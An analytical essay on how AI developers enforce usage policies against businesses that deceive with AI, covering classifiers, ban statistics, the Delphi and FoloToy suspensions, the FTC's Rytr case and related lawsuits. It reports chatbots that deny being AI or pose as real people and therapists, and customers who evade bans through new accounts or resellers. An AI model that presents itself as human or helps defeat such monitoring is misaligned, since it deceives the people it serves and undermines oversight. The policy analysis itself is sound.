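Developers' usage policies differed widely in April 2024. Klyman sorted the prohibitions in 30 developers' policies from that month into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy covered 69 categories, OpenAI's covered 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered six. All 30 prohibited content that breaks the law, so a policy with a short list was not necessarily weak. For example, a fake review that violates the FTC's rule would have breached all of them.

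Five developers restricted automated publishing. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did not let customers post its models' text without human intervention anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. A developer can apply such a rule without establishing what the customer intended, but the rule also restricts harmless uses, such as a clearly labeled automated weather report.

Twelve of the 30 developers published the weights of their main models, and their policies listed an average of 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for the other 18. Klyman offers several explanations, including that developers give up little by adding prohibitions they cannot enforce. These developers usually put their rules in a copyright licence, but it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Even if it does, a developer may be unable to sue someone who received the model from another licensee.

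Meta's Llama licences also require users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against claims arising from their use. If the mattress shop's customers sued Meta over reviews written with Llama, the shop would have to cover Meta's costs, though it might not be able to pay. Other companies released model weights without rules of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had a policy for its API customers but released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under a standard software licence with no use restrictions. A fake-review business could have avoided Mistral's policy by downloading the model.

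Klyman expects usage policies to work best on companies, because they fear legal trouble, and to have less effect on individuals. This is plausible for a national newspaper with a legal department, but much less so for a dating studio that instructs its chatbots to deflect requests for video calls. A business willing to defraud its customers is unlikely to worry about breaking a supplier's terms.

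Klyman also objects that developers use these policies to shift responsibility to users, some of whom are badly placed to bear it. The shift seems fair for the mattress shop, which chose to deceive. The objection is stronger for a small business that calls its bot Emma and doesn't know that the model tends to deny being an AI, because a contract clause doesn't give the business the developer's knowledge of the model.

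### From a flagged message to a ban

Enforcement often starts with software that examines individual exchanges. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular violations. Several can monitor a conversation at once, each for one type of harm. A classifier for fake reviews might detect a request for reviews in the voices of forty buyers. The second Maya would be harder to detect this way, since her messages are fraudulent only because of what the dating app has promised elsewhere.

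A developer can also look for patterns in account behaviour. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions that OpenAI investigates anomalies in API traffic to discover new forms of abuse. Anthropic's policy forbids several practices that leave such patterns, including automated account creation, fraudulent payment, and spreading one scheme over many accounts to avoid detection. These signals are useful against organised networks such as the dating studio's, but an established publisher with a single account would produce none of them.

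Outside complaints can tell the developer about things it cannot see, such as the false biography on the website or the promise in the advertisement. But somebody first has to find out which model is involved. A reader who suspects that Laura Brandt does not exist has no way of knowing whether to write to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's disclosure rule doesn't help the reader, because a business need not name the model when it tells users that they are dealing with AI.

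The next step is to decide whether a flag is right, and rarity causes the same trouble here as it does with AI-written reviews. Suppose a developer hosts 10,000 chatbots with human-sounding personas and 1% of them, or 100, deceive their users. A detector that catches 90% of the deceivers flags 90. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, that adds 495 honest businesses. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general:

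share of flags that are right = (share that deceive × share of these caught) ÷ (share that deceive × share of these caught + share that are honest × share of these wrongly flagged)

The 1% is an assumption. If 10% of the personas deceived, two out of three of the same detector's flags would be correct. With 1%, the developer would have to cut the share of honest personas flagged from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. A developer that banned every flagged account in the first example would close the accounts of more than five honest businesses for each dishonest one.

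A second check helps if it uses different evidence, such as an investigator's review of each flagged company's advertising. If this check had the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 deceivers and wrongly confirm about 25 of the 495 honest businesses. About 77% of the confirmed companies would be deceivers, but the two checks together would miss 19 of the original 100. A second classifier that reads the same system prompt would probably do worse, because it could easily make the same mistake as the first about an honest companion app.

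In 2023, OpenAI described escalating penalties for users who repeatedly submit prohibited requests, from a warning to a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Anthropic's current policy lets it warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access, if it only suspects a violation. Acting on suspicion allows a quick response but makes appeals more important. Both companies allow them.

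Usage policies are harder to enforce when models are sold through intermediaries. A cloud company that resells several developers' models would have to enforce each developer's policy, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the systems to do so. Closer monitoring would also take some privacy away from honest customers.

A ban does not necessarily end the deception. Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through a new account or someone else's, but it can enforce that rule only if it recognises them. A company with a new name, email address and payment card may look like a new customer. It can also move its prompts to another developer's model, often within a day or so. If it does, the first developer's records will show a successful ban even though the deception continues.

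### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans and appeals. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
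|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Customers appealed at nearly the same rate as before, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have become more generous on appeal, or started banning a different mix of users.

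The overturn rate covers only bans that were appealed, so it doesn't measure how many bans were wrong overall. If every wrongly banned customer had appealed and won, there would have been 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of the total. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million. The lower figure is surely too low, because some honest customers will have switched to another company instead of appealing. The higher one is probably too high, since somebody who has opened a thousand accounts for spam has little reason to appeal.

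Anthropic also described the bans differently in the two reports. In August 2025, it referred only to violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it added violations of its terms of service and of its supported-region policy, which restricts where people may use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the later increase could therefore come from bans on these added grounds.

The totals can't show how much business deception Anthropic stopped, mainly because they mix bans for different violations. A programmer who logs in from an unsupported country and an operation that mass-produces fake reviews each count as one banned account. The share of bans for deception and the share that hit businesses are not public, so deception bans could have fallen while the total rose eightfold. The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of harm, because the dating studio spread a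 single scheme over many accounts, while another business could deceive just as many people from one.

Anthropic could break down its bans by type of violation, which would give outsiders far more information than the total does. For the same half-year, it divided its child-safety reports into those that came from matching known images (12,614) and those that came from a classifier that looks for new ones (2,018). The company's EU transparency report doesn't fill the gap, because it covers certain features of Claude.ai and not the API on which businesses build their products.

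Bans at other companies can also have little to do with deception. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe losing access after they connected third-party tools to Google's models. A later post announced an automated reversal for all affected accounts. If Google had published a half-yearly total of bans, it could have included these programmers as well as scammers.

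OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases but give no totals, so they cannot show how much deception the company stops. The February 2026 report covered a fake Indonesian dating agency and accounts whose users posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

### Dean.Bot

Two actions against named businesses can be traced in public sources from the first complaint to the outcome. In January 2024 a political group called We Deserve Better was supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. It hired Delphi, a start-up, to build a chatbot that imitated Phillips's voice. Delphi built it on OpenAI's technology.

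The bot's greeting, quoted by Spectrum News (2024), introduced it as "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips" and warned that it might say things that were wrong. This met the standard that chatbots disclose they are AI, but OpenAI's policy also prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. OpenAI told reporters that the account holder had knowingly violated both rules. Delphi said that it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable.

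The Washington Post asked the group about OpenAI's rules before OpenAI imposed any ban. Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's founders, then asked Delphi to remove ChatGPT from the bot and use open-source models instead. The Post published its article on a Friday, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late that day, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. Delphi then took the bot offline.

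If Delphi had already made the switch, as Krisiloff's account suggests, the bot stopped because Delphi chose to comply, not because the suspension technically disabled it. Delphi apologised to OpenAI and banned political organisations from its own platform, extending OpenAI's rule to customers who had no contract with OpenAI. The sanction worked because Delphi was a legitimate start-up with other business to protect. A company that existed only to run the bot would have had less reason to comply.

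### FoloToy

The other action concerns child safety rather than deception, so it is relevant here only as an example of enforcement. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear named Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Researchers talked to the bear and several other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), an annual report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Kumma explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail.

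OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report's publication on 13 November 2025. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that a spokesperson had confirmed the suspension to the consumer group. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit, which lasted a week. By 28 November the bear was on sale again, according to Malay Mail (2025).

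It then became unclear whether the ban was still in force. FoloToy's website let customers choose their bear's model, and the choices included two versions of GPT-5.1, a new OpenAI model. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, took this as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the ban, but neither company confirmed it. In 2026 OpenAI told the consumer group that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1 (Landymore, *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*).

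FoloToy may be making a false claim about its product, or it may have opened another account under a different name, gone through a reseller, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models and called it something else. OpenAI could probably learn more by buying a bear, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching its own logs for that sentence, at least where it keeps logs. Customers and parents cannot search those logs, so they have to choose whether to believe FoloToy or OpenAI.

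OpenAI suspended both Delphi and FoloToy after outsiders had publicised the problem. These cases don't prove that it acts only under public pressure, because it found the fake dating agency through its own investigation, and a ban that nobody reports leaves no public trace. But both products were openly on offer before the suspensions, and there is no sign that OpenAI had objected to either.

### Checks by outsiders

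The consumer group then tested how closely developers examine new business customers. Its researchers signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was meant for children. The other four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. On three of the platforms, the researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each time in under 15 minutes.

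OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every business using its API and that it runs classifiers to protect minors. It was defending monitoring after sign-up, the method it adopted in 2022. If the developer also asked customers at sign-up what they were building, a dishonest customer could still lie, but the developer could compare the answer with later traffic. If a studio had said it was building a translation service and then sent two million flirtatious messages, the developer could easily find the mismatch, and the studio could hardly claim a misunderstanding.

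The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, criticised the "almost nonexistent safety requirements" for businesses that use AI models through an API. Six months later it reviewed the published policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none had made the changes it recommended. The review covered only documents, so it could not show what the companies did in private.

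*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) looked at products instead. OpenAI's GPT Store offers customised versions of ChatGPT built by outside users. OpenAI's rules banned those meant for romantic relationships, but a search for "girlfriend" returned several. According to the paper, blocking words in titles would not solve the problem, because builders can replace a banned word with a synonym. This lapse is harder to excuse than a failure to recognise the second Maya, because OpenAI hosted these bots and displayed their descriptions in its own shop, and the violation was visible in the title.

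*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on what they disclose, using 100 indicators ranging from training data to usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI disclosed, along with some information that OpenAI did not. IBM scored 95, so the low scores elsewhere were not inevitable.

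The fall somewhat exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. Even so, Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to publish. Policy enforcement had been one of the stronger areas in 2024, when several developers explained for the first time how their policies operated and how they enforced them. In 2025, the topics companies disclosed least about included how people use their models and with what effects, which outsiders would need to know to judge enforcement. The index also measures disclosure rather than effectiveness, so a developer can earn points for clearly describing a process that catches almost no violators.

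### Evidence that would show enforcement works

Developers could start by reporting bans for deception separately from other bans, and bans of business customers separately from bans of individuals. For each scheme, they could report how they found it, how long it had run and how many people it had reached. With a network as busy as the dating studio's, a ban after two days would protect many more people than a ban after five months. A fall in the number of people reached per scheme would be better evidence of progress than a rise in bans.

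Developers would also need to check what happened after a ban. Three months later, an investigator could see whether the same website still features invented experts or the same app still offers false profiles. If so, the ban has inconvenienced the business without helping the people it deceives. Developers that share findings, as Anthropic says it did about the dating studio, could also learn whether a banned customer had moved to a competitor. Without this follow-up, each developer could report a successful ban when the business had only switched to another developer's model.

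Missed cases are the hardest to count because they do not appear in any enforcement record. A developer could estimate how many there are by having people review a random sample of the persona deployments that its software did not flag. It could also estimate how many bans were wrong by having people review a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed. These estimates could replace the assumed numbers in the 10,000-chatbot example.

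Outsiders could measure detection directly by planting deceptive test bots and recording how many the developer finds and how quickly. The testers would also have to play the customers, so that no real person was deceived. OpenAI currently prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a tester who built a convincing fake-review service might lose access. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement can keep researchers out. A developer that wanted independent evidence about its enforcement would first have to promise not to ban the testers.

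## Decisions by regulators and courts

A developer can close a customer's account on suspicion, but a regulator has to show that somebody broke the law. A case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, raised the question of how far up the supply chain American consumer law applies. The FTC banned Rytr's review generator in December 2024 and lifted the ban a year later, although the facts had not changed.

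### Rytr's review generator

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr offered 43 writing tools for uses such as emails, blogs and story plots. One, added in April 2021, wrote testimonials and reviews. A subscriber chose a language and a tone, such as "critical" or "convincing", set a level of creativity and typed a few keywords. Unlimited text from all the tools cost $29 a month. The complaint does not name the model behind the service, and the FTC brought no charge against the model's developer.

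The tool made up details that subscribers left out. One person entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. A request about a roof inspection produced a review whose supposed author was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years.

Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, more than 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address.

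The FTC brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The first relied on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which those who supply others with the means to mislead the public can themselves break the law. In the second, the FTC alleged that the service was an unfair practice because it was likely to harm shoppers.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. The order imposed no fine. It also did not restrict Rytr's other tools, so a subscriber could presumably still have used one of them to generate a review.

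Three consumer groups wanted the FTC to require Rytr to block bulk requests as well, but the FTC (2024) declined in its replies to public comments. It also told critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that offering a review generator was not in itself illegal, and that the case depended on how little input the tool needed and how many reviews it produced.

### The two dissents

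The FTC approved the Rytr order by three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected that the complaint did not identify a single published review generated by Rytr. He argued that, under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would also be breaking the law, because somebody might use their products to deceive.

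Ferguson traced the doctrine to *Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. A manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool, and argued that the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because the shops' customers did not know. Later cases dealt with mislabelled art, boards made for illegal lotteries, and sales material that pyramid scheme organisers gave to recruits.

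In Ferguson's view, the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His main precedent is *Waltham Watch*, from 1963, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to mislead buyers about who had made the clocks. The clockmaker knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it. Copyright law has a similar rule. The Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for illegal copying because the machine also had lawful uses, but it allowed claims against a file-sharing company that had promoted infringement. The FTC had accepted the need for knowledge earlier in 2024, when it removed a means-and-instrumentalities clause from a rule on impersonating businesses and officials. Commenters had warned that the clause would punish unwitting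 suppliers, and the FTC proposed a version that required knowledge or reason to know.

The other dissenter, Holyoak (2024), defended the tool as a drafting aid in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. The tool offered up to three versions to compare, which she argued would be odd if subscribers were meant to post the text unread. She also argued that a false draft could even improve an honest review, since an owner who reads that her dog is shedding less may remember that it is shedding more and report that.

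Holyoak also complained that agencies use settlements to establish theories that a court would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour out of caution. Her warning is fair, but it applies equally to the later decision to remove the ban, which matched her view. Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal, so no court has tested either interpretation of the law.

### Why the Commission reversed itself

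By the end of 2025, Ferguson chaired the FTC, which was down to two members. The White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review old orders and seek to undo those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order, according to the FTC. Truth in Advertising's *Rytr* gives the date as 22 December.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC accepted that a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception in "at least three situations", but found that the facts in the complaint fitted none of them.

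| Situation | Older example | Why the Commission found that it did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers | A company that gave shops a misleading list price to repeat | Rytr had not created such material; its customers might have, but the complaint did not allege that they had created and used a single false review |
| The product or service is inherently deceptive | Boards made for illegal lotteries | An honest customer could use the tool for a first draft |
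| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law | Waltham's trademark licence | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use, or that anyone had published the reviews |

The Commission's reading of the complaint on deceptive material is open to question, because the unfairness charge does allege that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content". The underlying disagreement is about who the author is when a customer types two words and a model adds the details. The comparison with pencils doesn't help much here, because a pencil doesn't add details such as two years' experience of a roofing company.

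The Commission has a better case on whether the tool was inherently deceptive. Consumer Reports (2024), the American product-testing organisation, argued that an honest user would have had to replace most of the invented details with her own, which leaves little reason to use the tool. It noted that Rytr's website had advertised "four easy steps", none of which was editing. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, added that shoppers have no economic incentive to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr aimed its marketing at companies and entrepreneurs. But one subscription covered all 43 tools, and there was also a free version, so somebody who used Rytr for emails could have tried it on a review of her plumber at no extra cost. The tool therefore differs from the lottery boards, which had no honest use, even though honest use of it was probably rare.

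The finding on knowledge is the hardest to accept. One customer used Rytr to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services, far more than one person could write from experience. A researcher building a detector might conceivably want that many samples, but the customer was more likely a moving company or someone working for one. Consumer Reports argued that a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that consumers "may possibly be deceived", and that Rytr's own records gave it reason enough. The Commission replied, in effect, that generating many reviews does not prove that anyone published them. The FTC's staff might have found evidence of publication in 2024 by searching review sites for sentences from Rytr's records. A few exact matches would have answered the dissenters' main objection, though the staff would still have had to show what Rytr had reason to know.

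### Whether the tool was unfair

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In 2024 the FTC reasoned that fake reviews lead people to waste money and take sales from honest competitors, that shoppers cannot tell a generated review from a real one, and that the review-generating tool had practically no legitimate use.

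In 2025 the FTC found that the complaint had not shown that the tool caused injury or was likely to. It also rejected the claim that the tool had no benefits, quoting the complaint's description of a service that writes "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly". This is odd evidence of a benefit, since a seller of replica handbags would pay for the same qualities. The more persuasive point is that the FTC had never tried to measure honest use.

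Consumer Reports compared Rytr with Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques without verifying that they owned the bank account. The FTC successfully sued Qchex, although other people committed the frauds. Consumer Reports wanted companies to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, but did not ask for strict liability. It thought that Rytr should at least have capped the number of reviews per product and watched for abuse.

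The same reasoning led Consumer Reports to treat general-purpose models more leniently. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked for them. But the developer of a general-purpose model has to anticipate far more kinds of misuse than Rytr did, and a clumsy restriction could block many honest requests. Consumer Reports still saw a strong case for OpenAI to take at least some measures, but did not specify which.

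Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* interprets the 2025 order as largely rejecting liability for neutral tools. This is right about suppliers that know nothing of their customers' plans. However, the Commission did not rule out liability for suppliers that do know, and developers now read some of their customers' traffic to enforce their policies, which could give them that knowledge.

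### The three situations applied to other suppliers

Applying the Commission's three situations to the suppliers of invented authors and undisclosed chatbots is analysis, not law, and a court could decide any of these cases differently.

A content vendor that sells a finished air purifier guide signed "Laura Brandt" probably supplies deceptive marketing material. The vendor delivers the text with the false author already in it, so the deception doesn't depend on what the customer adds. It also shouldn't matter whether the publisher was fooled or complicit, because the manufacturer in *Winsted Hosiery* was held responsible even though the shops knew its labels were false. AdVon's defence, that publishers decide how much AI goes into their content, would therefore not excuse the false names. It is less certain that a magazine's buying guide counts as marketing, although a commission on each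 sale makes it look like marketing. Consumer law would be hard to apply at all to an invented columnist who writes about local politics.

A federal appeals court decided a very similar case in *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). LeadClick managed a network of marketers who advertised diet products on fake news sites. The sites showed pictures of supposed reporters said to have tested the products, followed by comments from invented customers. LeadClick mostly left the writing to the marketers, but it knew about the sites and sometimes asked for changes. The court held it liable. Ferguson cites the case for the rule that a company is liable for its affiliates' deception if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or fails to stop it when it could.

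A developer of a general model is in a much stronger position if it has had no notice of the deception. Its product has many honest uses and it does not advertise a testimonial feature, so the comparison with pencils suits it better than it suited Rytr. The developer's position is less certain when the model invents a career unprompted, as one did for the neurosurgeon in Diep's experiment. A claimant could argue that the developer's own system produced the deceptive material. The 2025 order weighs against that argument because it treats what the tool wrote as the customers' creation.

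A developer knows about the deception once its investigator reads a dating studio's system prompt, finds the app advertised as offering real singles, and concludes that the personas deceive people. If the developer keeps selling the studio access, it is in much the same position as Waltham, which knew and took no action. Closing the accounts promptly would avoid Waltham's failure, although no fixed number of days determines whether the developer acted in time.

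An automatic flag alone would be weak evidence that the developer had reason to know a particular business was deceiving people, because most of the flagged businesses in the earlier example of 10,000 chatbots were honest. If a second, independent check confirmed the flag, the developer would find it much harder to defend continuing to supply that customer.

The knowledge requirement also gives developers a reason not to monitor how customers use their products. A company that keeps no logs will rarely have actual knowledge of deception. Constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known, limits this tactic only if courts ask what a reasonable developer would have checked, and the Rytr order gives them little reason to do so. The Commission had evidence that one customer had generated 83,000 reviews, but it did not ask what Rytr should have concluded from this.

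### Action against businesses that post fake reviews

On the day it released Rytr from its ban, the FTC also sent letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* notes that the agency did not name them. The two actions were consistent, since the Commission had decided to pursue those who misused the tool instead of restricting the tool itself.

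The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits selling or buying fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and presenting a review site as independent when the reviewed company controls it. It also covers undisclosed reviews by insiders, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, the FTC confirmed that the rule applies to AI-generated fakes. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, about a month after the Rytr complaint, so that case rested on Section 5 alone.

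The rule deals with reviews and testimonials, so it fits an invented customer better than an invented journalist. Readers may not see a magazine's buying guide as either a review or a testimonial.

Enforcement began slowly. DLA Piper (2025) counted one case by the end of 2025, against Growth Cave, which was mainly about false promises of earnings. The first detailed case on fake reviews came in April 2026. The FTC accused TruHeight, which sold gummies and shakes that supposedly make children taller, of posting several thousand five-star reviews that its own employees had written. TruHeight had also offered customers free products and discounts for five-star reviews.

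According to Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*, the complaint also alleges that TruHeight bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, which posed as people and used chatbots like ChatGPT to write comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. One of the founders complained to a contractor that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people" and that users were spotting them. This shows that the founder wanted users to mistake the bots for people, and regulators rarely find intent to deceive written down so plainly.

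The FTC brought the case only against TruHeight and its two founders, not against the contractor or any developer. A contractor that supplied profiles knowing they would be presented as satisfied customers would seem to fit the knowledge situation in the Rytr order, and perhaps the other two situations. According to Truth in Advertising, the complaint mentions ChatGPT only as an example of the kind of chatbot involved, so there was little basis for a charge against OpenAI in particular.

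Ferguson (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, praised the case, and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, joined him. The same two had released Rytr. Most of the statement is about unproven health claims for children's products, and the fake profiles appear only in a footnote. The settlement set a judgment of $4 million but suspended part of it because TruHeight and its founders could not pay. According to the FTC, they owe $750,000 under the final order. The FTC thus obtained an order against the deployer, but it could not collect most of the judgment even though the defendant cooperated.

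In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which had advertised local repair businesses that did not exist. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes listings that gave local addresses and telephone numbers, although the company employed no technicians. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) adds that the company posted fake five-star reviews for these businesses, and that private plaintiffs had begun class actions over similar practices under state laws in Florida, California and Illinois. The private suits matter for the division of responsibility because they do not depend on the FTC's priorities, and the Rytr order does not bind state courts.

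The fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including a claim that it had suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. Other claims concerned shipping promises, problems with purchases and the company's supply chain, so the total does not measure what a company would pay for review deception alone.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a business chatbot is about an error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the flight and then claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

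In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also found that the chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

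Air Canada did not want the error and gained almost nothing from it, but it was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The garden-tool shop whose bot promises ten years of warranty could be held liable for the same reason. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary, since a company that printed the wrong refund policy in a brochure would also be responsible for the mistake.

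The ruling does not settle developers' responsibility, since Moffatt sued only the airline and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. He used the chatbot in the month ChatGPT was released, so it may well have been an older, scripted bot. If a model supplied by a developer had caused the error, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money from the developer under their contract, but Moffatt would not have needed to know about the developer to bring his claim against the airline.

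### Claims against vendors and chatbot makers

Two American lawsuits have targeted companies further up the supply chain, though neither concerns false authors or reviews. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to Workday, and on Mobley's account its software took part in deciding which applicants advanced.

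The judge distinguished Workday's software from a tool that carries out an employer's criteria, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants. This distinction is relevant to the argument about pencils, because a supplier whose software makes the decision, or invents the roofer, does more than one whose product only records what the customer wants. In May 2025 the judge also let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. Neither order decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

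The agency theory would be hard to apply to deception. Federal discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and Workday built its product for hiring. A firm like Bland, which uses its own voice models to conduct sales calls for clients, resembles Workday fairly closely, but a developer that answers millions of unrelated requests through an API does not, because no client has given it a particular job.

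*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a company that was both developer and deployer. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. Garcia alleged that these characters presented themselves as real people and, in one case, as a licensed therapist. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about how it worked, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, so the company could be liable for defects in the app's design.

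Garcia also sued Google, which she said had helped develop the underlying technology. The judge allowed her to proceed with claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the harm. This part of the ruling matters most for model developers because the judge accepted that an app's supplier could share liability. But Garcia alleged that the app's founders came from Google and that Google knew of the risks, which is a much closer relationship than a developer ordinarily has with an API customer.

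In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges may follow it but need not. Product liability would also be hard to apply to fake reviews, because a model that writes a convincing review for a dishonest seller has worked as the seller intended, whereas a companion app that tells a lonely teenager it is human may have a design defect.

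### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing that information. Section 230 therefore usually protects a review site that hosts the mattress shop's fake reviews, but not the shop itself, because the reviews are its own.

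It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects the developer. A developer could argue that the customer is the provider of the text because the customer's instructions determined it. A claimant could point to the dog shampoo example, in which the customer typed a few words and the software supplied the whole experience. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect a system that generates content, but his remark was not a ruling. In *LeadClick*, the appeals court refused protection because the company had helped to develop the fake news sites and was being held liable for its own conduct. Under that reasoning, a vendor that invents authors would be unlikely to receive immunity.

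Much of the argument so far has not addressed whether Section 230 applies. Character Technologies instead based its request for dismissal on the First Amendment, which protects speech against the government. The Rytr dissents and the 2025 order did not rely on Section 230 either.

The two defences are hard to combine. Under Section 230, a developer has to say that the text came from somebody else, but if it claims First Amendment protection for the text as its own speech, it comes close to admitting authorship. It can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' rights to write and to receive information, as Character Technologies did with its users' right to receive the characters' output.

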